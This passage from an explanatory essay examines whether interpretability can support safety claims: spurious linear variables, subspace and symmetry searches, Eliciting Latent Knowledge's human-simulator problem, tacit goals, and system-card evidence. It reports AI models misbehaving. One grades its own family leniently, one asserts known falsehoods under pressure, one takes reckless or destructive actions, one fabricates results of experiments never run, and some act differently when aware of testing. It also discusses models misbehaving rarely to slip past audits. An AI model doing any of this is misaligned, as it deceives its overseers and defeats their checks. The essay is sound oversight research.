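Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the framework and notes that no pretrained language model was then known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can stretch a vector.

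Linear maps can still mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how a map can join two unrelated directions into one apparent variable. Suppose a model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and chooses between "is" and "are" according to the sign of n. For a single person n is −1, and the model writes "is". Gender has no influence on this choice. Now describe the same activations by the coordinates

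y₁ = g and y₂ = n − g.

If we replace a man's y₁ with a woman's, keep y₂ and convert back, n rises from −1 to 1 and the model outputs "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb only because of the choice of coordinates.

The team trained maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear map to two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, these maps produced the false link between gender and verb number. In Llama 3.1 8B, they seemed to find a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Swapping it changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the carrying algorithm predicts. But when the team removed the two coordinates, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after removing two random ones. The model can therefore add without the supposed carry variable. This is strong evidence against the variable but not conclusive, since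 language models sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Rotations alone did not reliably produce these effects, though the researchers prove that rotations alone can do so under stricter conditions. So scoring by intervention is necessary but not sufficient, even with simple maps. Wu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the permutation networks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states more generally that agreement under intervention does not establish where in the network each variable is.

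### Searching for subspaces

Several newer methods look for subspaces instead of single directions, which suits cyclic variables. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that if too few latents can be active together, an ordinary SAE needs more and more directions to describe a multidimensional feature as the allowed error shrinks. For a circle with one active latent at a time, it needs 32 directions to keep the error within 10% of the radius and 315 to keep it within 1%. If two latents can be active, four directions describe the circle perfectly. Even then, the sparsity penalty favours extra directions. On a circle of radius 1, the penalty for a point halfway between two perpendicular directions is 1.41 if the SAE uses both of them and 1 if the point has its own direction.

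Dalili and Mahdavi's sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses groups of directions instead of single directions. It activates only a few groups for each input and penalizes groups that use more dimensions than they need. They prove that in an idealized case with one feature, the best solution is a single group that spans exactly that feature's subspace. In Mistral 7B, the main group for months arranged all twelve in a ring in calendar order. Eight groups responded to month names, and the top two carried 67% of the activity. In an ordinary SAE, 77 latents responded, and the top 12 carried 28%. The grouped SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately than the ordinary one.

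Bhalla and colleagues used ordinary SAEs and grouped their latents afterwards. They tested this on artificial 128-dimensional activations, each the sum of points from a few known curved shapes. An SAE with 512 latents described each shape with a small, stable set of latents only when about four could be active at once. When fewer could be active, unrelated groups of latents each covered part of a shape, and when more could, many redundant latents responded to each point. The researchers then grouped the latents by fitting a model of which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. The groups matched the true shapes without any labels, even for SAEs that allowed too few or too many active latents. In real language models the grouping is less reliable, because some latents respond to several concepts.

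*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn) uses a rotation of the activations instead of an SAE. The method divides the rotated coordinates into blocks and adjusts the rotation so that each point has a close neighbour within every block. In the two-plane code, the right division puts all the pictures on five spots in one plane and three in the other. A division that mixes position with hue spreads them over more spots, so neighbours are farther apart when the activations are noisy. The method also merges blocks that share too much information.

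Huang and Hahn tested the method on a small network that stored 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. The method recovered the two groups' subspaces almost perfectly. For GPT-2, they used five cases in which earlier studies had worked out what information a circuit passes along. They measured how concentrated the effect of changing that information was in one subspace, on a scale where 0 means an even spread. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random division and 0.38 for the better of two divisions based on the directions of greatest variance.

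These results concern hidden causes and cyclic variables that already have their own subspaces. On the one-circle code, even a perfect subspace method would return the circle as a single unit, which describes the geometry correctly but doesn't separate position from hue.

### Searching for symmetries

Another approach is to look for the transformations themselves. *LieDiscover* (2026) describes two earlier methods, LieGG and LieSD, that identify continuous symmetries from trained networks. The idea rests on *generators*, matrices that describe an infinitely small step of a transformation. If a function F stays the same when its input x moves in the direction Ax, then

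∇F(x) · Ax = 0 for every x,

where ∇F is the gradient of F. For example, F = x₁² + x₂² has the gradient (2x₁, 2x₂), and a small rotation moves the point in the direction (−x₂, x₁), so the product is zero. The equation is linear in A, which means that a computer can solve for the generators from enough sample points, without a list of candidates.

Constant matrices can describe only linear transformations, so *LieDiscover* searches for explicit formulas that also cover nonlinear ones. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) finds the symmetry while training the predictor rather than afterwards. Neither approach applies directly to position and hue, because their symmetry groups are finite and have no infinitely small steps.

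For a finite group, one could search for rotations that map the set of activations onto itself. On the one-circle code, where the other tools fail, this search would recover both product factors without any labels. Exactly 15 rotations preserve the 15 points, and they form the group Z₁₅. This group splits in only one way, into rotations by multiples of 72 degrees, which move the shape, and rotations by multiples of 120 degrees, which recolour it.

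On the lookup table, however, all of the about 1.3 trillion reorderings of the 15 units preserve the set of activations. The geometry therefore contains no information about position or hue, and the search would have to keep only the reorderings that change the model's answers in a lawful way.

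## What can an overseer infer from the factors found in a model?

Suppose a search of a model's activations turns up a subspace that seems to encode one variable, such as the hue of a shape or whether a user has approved an action. An overseer usually wants to conclude more than that, for example that the model acts on this variable and will continue to do so. That conclusion depends on five claims:

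1. The task has factors that match variables people care about.
2. Training makes the network encode them separately.
3. Tools can find them.
4. The model's behaviour depends on them.
5. All of this still holds for new inputs and after further training.

### Testing the chain

| Claim | Settings that support it | Settings where it fails or lacks a test |
|---|---|---|
| Factors match variables people care about | Hidden processes that researchers built, calendars, decimal digits | Honesty, intent and other concepts without an agreed definition |
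| Training separates them | Independent processes in small transformers, weekday and hour in Llama 3.1 8B | Product factors in group composition, where most neurons should be mixed |
| Tools find them | Known cyclic variables, hidden causes with their own subspaces | The one-circle code, dictionaries that change with the random seed |
| Behaviour depends on them | Llama's addition neurons, Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts | The language timer, the false carry variable |
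| They persist | Modular addition with randomly scattered gaps in the data | Digits never shown upright, noisy processes whose factored code spread out as training continued |

Most of the supporting evidence concerns independent hidden causes or irreducible components. The successes with product factors come mainly from networks whose designers supplied the split. None of these studies tested all five claims on one variable in a large model. The work on Llama's arithmetic and Haiku's character counts comes closest, but it examined finished models and did not test whether the structure survives further training.

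Small doubts about each claim add up. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That is high enough to make a lead worth investigating. But suppose an overseer wants to rule out danger, and any of ten variables could make the model dangerous. If the five claims hold for each variable independently of the others, the probability that they hold for all ten is about half a percent.

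Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, accepts that finding features can be a good way to find examples of worrying behaviour, but distinguishes this from showing that a model has no dangerous features. That would require cataloguing all of the model's features, a strategy known as *enumerative safety*.

### Do different learners converge on the same variables?

An overseer could rely more on spontaneous factoring if the structure of the world led different learners to the same variables. Wentworth (2021) proposed in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that it does. A sled consists of an enormous number of molecules, but predicting when it will reach the bottom of a hill takes only its position, its speed and a few other numbers. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most physical systems have short summaries of the information that is relevant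 far away, that human concepts are mostly such summaries, and that many kinds of learner converge on them. If so, aligning AI with human values would be much simpler, because a model would already have the concepts to which those values refer. Wentworth adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

Evidence from trained networks fits the hypothesis in some cases and less well in others. Language models of many sizes, and even older word embeddings, encode numbers with waves of the same few frequencies. But networks trained on the same permutation task settled on different sets of irreps, and Llama 3.1 8B calculates with months using ordinary decimal addition rather than cycling through the 12 months.

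Two learners can also form the same summary but encode it differently, as the two-plane and one-circle codes do with position and hue. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the theory's claims and theorems, argues that the results do not address how a system encodes its abstractions. In reply, Wentworth accepted that several key claims still lacked theoretical support.

A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* doubted that the hypothesis covers the concepts that matter most for alignment. Short summaries work well in the natural sciences but less well in the social sciences, and human values and *corrigibility* (a system's willingness to accept correction) seem closer to the latter. Human concepts do help predict human writing, which makes language models more likely to learn them. But the clearest cases of convergence so far involve numbers and calendars, which have a simple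 structure that almost everyone describes the same way.

### When a model's variables need translating

Even if a model contains the right variable, people may be unable to get a truthful report of it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a computer that guards a diamond in a vault. The computer uses a neural network to predict what the vault's camera will show if a proposed plan is carried out. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video looks fine, although the network's activations may encode the theft.

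A possible remedy is a *reporter*, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters fit those cases equally well:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own variable for the diamond and reports its value.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

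They disagree only when the video fools people, and people cannot label those cases correctly. If the training data includes labels from people who were fooled, the human simulator achieves the lower loss. The same ambiguity would arise with coloured shapes if every labelled picture showed either a red shape on the left or a green one on the right. A probe for "red" and a probe for "left" would then be equally accurate on those pictures.

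The problem becomes harder if the predictor has no variable for the diamond. It might track atoms, or quantities that nobody has named, and translating these into human terms could be more complicated than simulating a person. Training might then favour the simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work even in this case, so for each proposal they tried to construct a possible model that would defeat it. They did not argue that such models were likely.

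A supporter of natural abstraction can reply that the translation will usually be short, because models and people converge on the same concepts. Llama's calendar arithmetic offers some support to both sides. Nobody studying calendars would look for a month numbered 14, but once researchers knew about it, translating it into February was simple. They could confirm the translation because they knew the right answers, which the overseer in the vault example does not.

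### Knowledge that no variable holds

Smith questions an assumption behind many searches for features, that everything a model has learned must be represented by a variable inside it. Smith considers it well supported that some or many features have their own directions (the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis), but speculative that nearly all of them do (the strong form). Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. A program's loop counter would violate this assumption, because it has a clear role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

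Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls knowledge *tacit* if a system acts on it without storing it as a distinct item. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search through many continuations favoured it, though no part of the system encodes the reason. Many animals behave as if they were pursuing reproductive success, but they do so through many separate habits, without any internal representation of that goal. If a language model pursued a goal this way, an overseer who searched for the goal's direction would find nothing and might be wrongly reassured.

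One commenter on the essay argued that directions are likely wherever a layer both combines concepts and makes decisions about them, since every decision has a boundary and every boundary has a direction perpendicular to it. Smith replied that the question is empirical, and that the main reason to believe in such directions is that researchers have found so many robust examples. Another commenter pointed out that current methods cannot distinguish a network without linear features from one whose linear features people do not understand.

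Those examples support the weak hypothesis but not the strong one. Smith adds that the strong one seems to predict that a large enough SAE should converge on a true set of features. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Later work found that SAEs trained from different random seeds share only some of their latents. This also counts against convergence, though poor optimization could explain it too.

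### Do honesty and intent have symmetries?

For position and hue, the symmetry group determines what a correct code must do, and an overseer can check whether a model's code does it without deciding what "position" ultimately means.

Truth has a small symmetry group of its own. Negating a statement twice restores it, so negation generates the two-element group Z₂. A variable t that holds the probability of a statement s should therefore satisfy

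t(not s) = 1 − t(s).

This condition can rule out bad candidates for a truth variable, but it does not identify the right one, because a variable that tracks what a typical person would believe also roughly satisfies it. People who believe a statement usually disbelieve its negation, so the symmetry cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

Honesty is a relation between what a model asserts and what it believes, and intent is a relation between an action and the outcome the model expects. Neither has an obvious group of reversible transformations, but both have invariances, meaning that some changes should make no difference. An honest answer to a factual question should not depend on who would like to hear it. A trustworthy model should also behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*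 (cheema, 2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance*. It is close to a Z₂ symmetry that swaps "test" and "real", but nobody knows how to apply the swap to a long task without changing anything else.

Invariance is also not enough, because a model that always lies is as consistent as one that never does. A better standard would test an internal variable's causal role and check the variable against cases with known answers. For instance, a variable for "the model knows this is false" should be active when the model had the correct information but asserted the opposite, and inactive when it made an honest mistake. Editing the variable should also change what the model asserts. This standard is weaker than a symmetry group because it depends on which cases are chosen, and an overseer cannot include cases that would fool everyone.

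### Checking behaviour directly

The least demanding alternative to trusting a factor is to transform the inputs and compare the network's answers. An overseer can check that a network ignores hue by recolouring each test picture, which takes one extra run per transformation. Rotating every test image would have exposed the failure on upright digits.

Two tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 follow this pattern. In one, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour after being told either that Claude or that another company's model had produced them. A fair grader would give the same score either way, but Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by 0.1 points out of 10. The other test, MASK, records a model's belief about a claim and then pressures the model to assert something else. Mythos 5.1 gave in more often than other recent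 Claude models. In its written reasoning, it recognized that the claims were false but went along with the request, partly because it judged the harm to be low.

Such tests reveal little about rare failures. If n randomly chosen tests produce no failure, an overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or one in a thousand for 3,000 tests. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 inputs has about a 74% chance of never appearing in those 3,000 tests. The bound applies to later use only if the inputs are similar and the model does not behave differently when tested.

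Anthropic examined whether a model could exploit this gap by deliberately misbehaving very rarely. When the researchers asked Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time, it never took the action in 4,000 samples unless the prompt supplied an explicit source of randomness or a working procedure for generating randomness.

An overseer cannot tell which internal variable a model uses by testing it on transformed inputs, so checking a supposed factor requires intervening on it. Let Eᵢⱼ be the average change in the answer to a question about factor j when the overseer edits factor i. If the model keeps its factors separate, the entries with i = j are large and the rest are close to zero. Weekday and clock time in Llama 3.1 8B came close to this pattern. A full check soon requires a lot of computation, because 1,000 supposed factors have 999,000 ordered pairs of different factors.

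Even a clean table of effects is not conclusive, as the false carry variable showed, so an overseer should also remove the factor and check whether performance drops.

A proof of performance, like those for the permutation networks, doesn't depend on sampled inputs, but it needs a mathematical definition of the right answer for every input. Nobody has such a definition for honesty, so for now a proof could at most cover narrower properties, such as whether a component ignores a particular part of its input.

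### Building the structure in

An overseer who knows a symmetry and has a say in the design does not have to wait for training to find it. For any network f and any finite group G, the average

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g · x), summed over all g in G,

is exactly invariant, because transforming x only changes the order of the terms. Averaging over three hues makes any classifier of the 15 pictures ignore hue, at three times the running cost.

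*Equivariant architectures* provide similar guarantees by sharing weights. A linear layer that maps 15 states to 15 states normally has 225 free weights. If it must be equivariant under Z₅ × Z₃, the weight between two states can depend only on the shift from one to the other, which leaves 15 free weights. Equivariance alone does not separate the factors, because the layer can still pass on all the mixed components. Excluding the mixed components leaves seven free weights. Excluding the pure hue components as well leaves five and makes the output invariant under recolouring.

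The nonlinear step between layers can undo the separation. If a unit receives u(p) + v(h), the sum of a position part and a hue part, its ReLU generally produces mixed components again. A designer who wants separate factors must therefore also keep them in separate units. The ReLU does preserve invariance, because if a unit's input does not change with hue, its output does not change either.

Built-in symmetry worked well when the researchers knew the task's symmetry group. For example, Gerken and Kessel's rotation-equivariant network was more consistent across orientations than an ordinary one. But building in a symmetry that the task lacks destroys information needed to solve it. A network that is invariant under all rotations cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9 if the 9 is a rotated 6.

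For concepts without a known group, designers can try to fix in advance where the network will encode them. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes such an attempt with colours. A small autoencoder compressed the red, green and blue values of each colour into four numbers and then reconstructed them. Extra terms in the loss did the following:

- pulled colours with the label "red" towards a chosen point, the anchor,
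- pulled vivid colours towards a plane,
- pulled all codes towards length 1,
- pushed different colours apart.

The labels were deliberately unreliable, and pure red received its label only about half the time. After training, the vivid colours still formed a colour wheel with red in the intended place. The other primary and secondary colours were evenly spaced around the wheel, though none of them had an anchor.

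The wheel is largely due to the other terms, which already confined vivid colours to a plane, fixed their distance from the centre and spread them out. The network had only a few hundred parameters, and colour has an unusually simple geometry. The experiment did not establish how much the structure reduces performance, and removing a single colour was left to later work.

Anchoring a concept such as deception would be harder because someone has to label examples. If people label only the deception they recognize, the anchored direction may come to mean "looks deceptive to a person", which again raises the human simulator problem. The network could also encode the concept elsewhere. To check, an overseer would have to erase the anchored direction and train new probes on what remains.

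### Internal evidence in current safety claims

AI companies publish *system cards*, documents that report how they tested a new model, and some now include evidence from model internals. Anthropic has used several methods to gather this evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, describes SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", taken from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal evidence indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

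For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used *natural language autoencoders*, which turn the activations at one token into a description in words. A Claude-based investigator looked for differences between these descriptions and what the model had written. In a coding session, the model reported that one of its two game strategies "wins decisively" in its own runs, although it had no tools for running code. The descriptions at those words referred to an invented experiment. In another case, the model gave sensible support to an emotionally dependent user over many simulated months, while the descriptions referred to a graded exercise.

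These autoencoders play the role of the reporter in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The coding example is the stronger evidence because the transcript shows that the experiment never took place. Nothing comparable confirms that the model regarded the conversation with the user as an exam, and the descriptions could instead reflect a resemblance between the conversation and training material. The method can also work when the model has not separated its variables, so its successes are not evidence of factoring.

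Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these analyses. But the investigator examined only transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the results do not show how often such differences occur. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so applying the findings to the released version assumes that further training left the relevant internal representations intact.

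Anthropic published figures on how often awareness of being tested appeared to shape Claude Mythos 5.2's choices, as Cheema describes. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored the internal evidence for this influence in each transcript from 1 to 10. Scores of 6 or higher, which require a link to a concrete choice, occurred in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A judge's opinion that an internal state influenced a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes that state. In one such experiment on another Claude model, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested, and deceptive behaviour increased.

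Evidence from a model's internals plays a limited part in Anthropic's overall case. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), it is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects it in all contexts and has gone unnoticed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this part of the report as more formal than its treatment of other risks. The claim rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of the actual training processes, and the alignment assessment. The system card for Mythos 5.1 includes the analysis of internals in that assessment as a check on whether a clever model could have fooled the behavioural tests. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity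 tests, not a finding about internals.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's main approaches as fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, but not inspection of model internals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to do well on those benchmarks.

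Outside reviewers have had varying access to the evidence. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR an unredacted report and other materials for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the August report. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing.

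METR (2026) relied on API access and some information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. With ordinary API access, a reviewer can transform a model's inputs and compare its answers, but cannot edit its activations, so testing whether a supposed internal factor controls behaviour would require deeper access or the company's cooperation.
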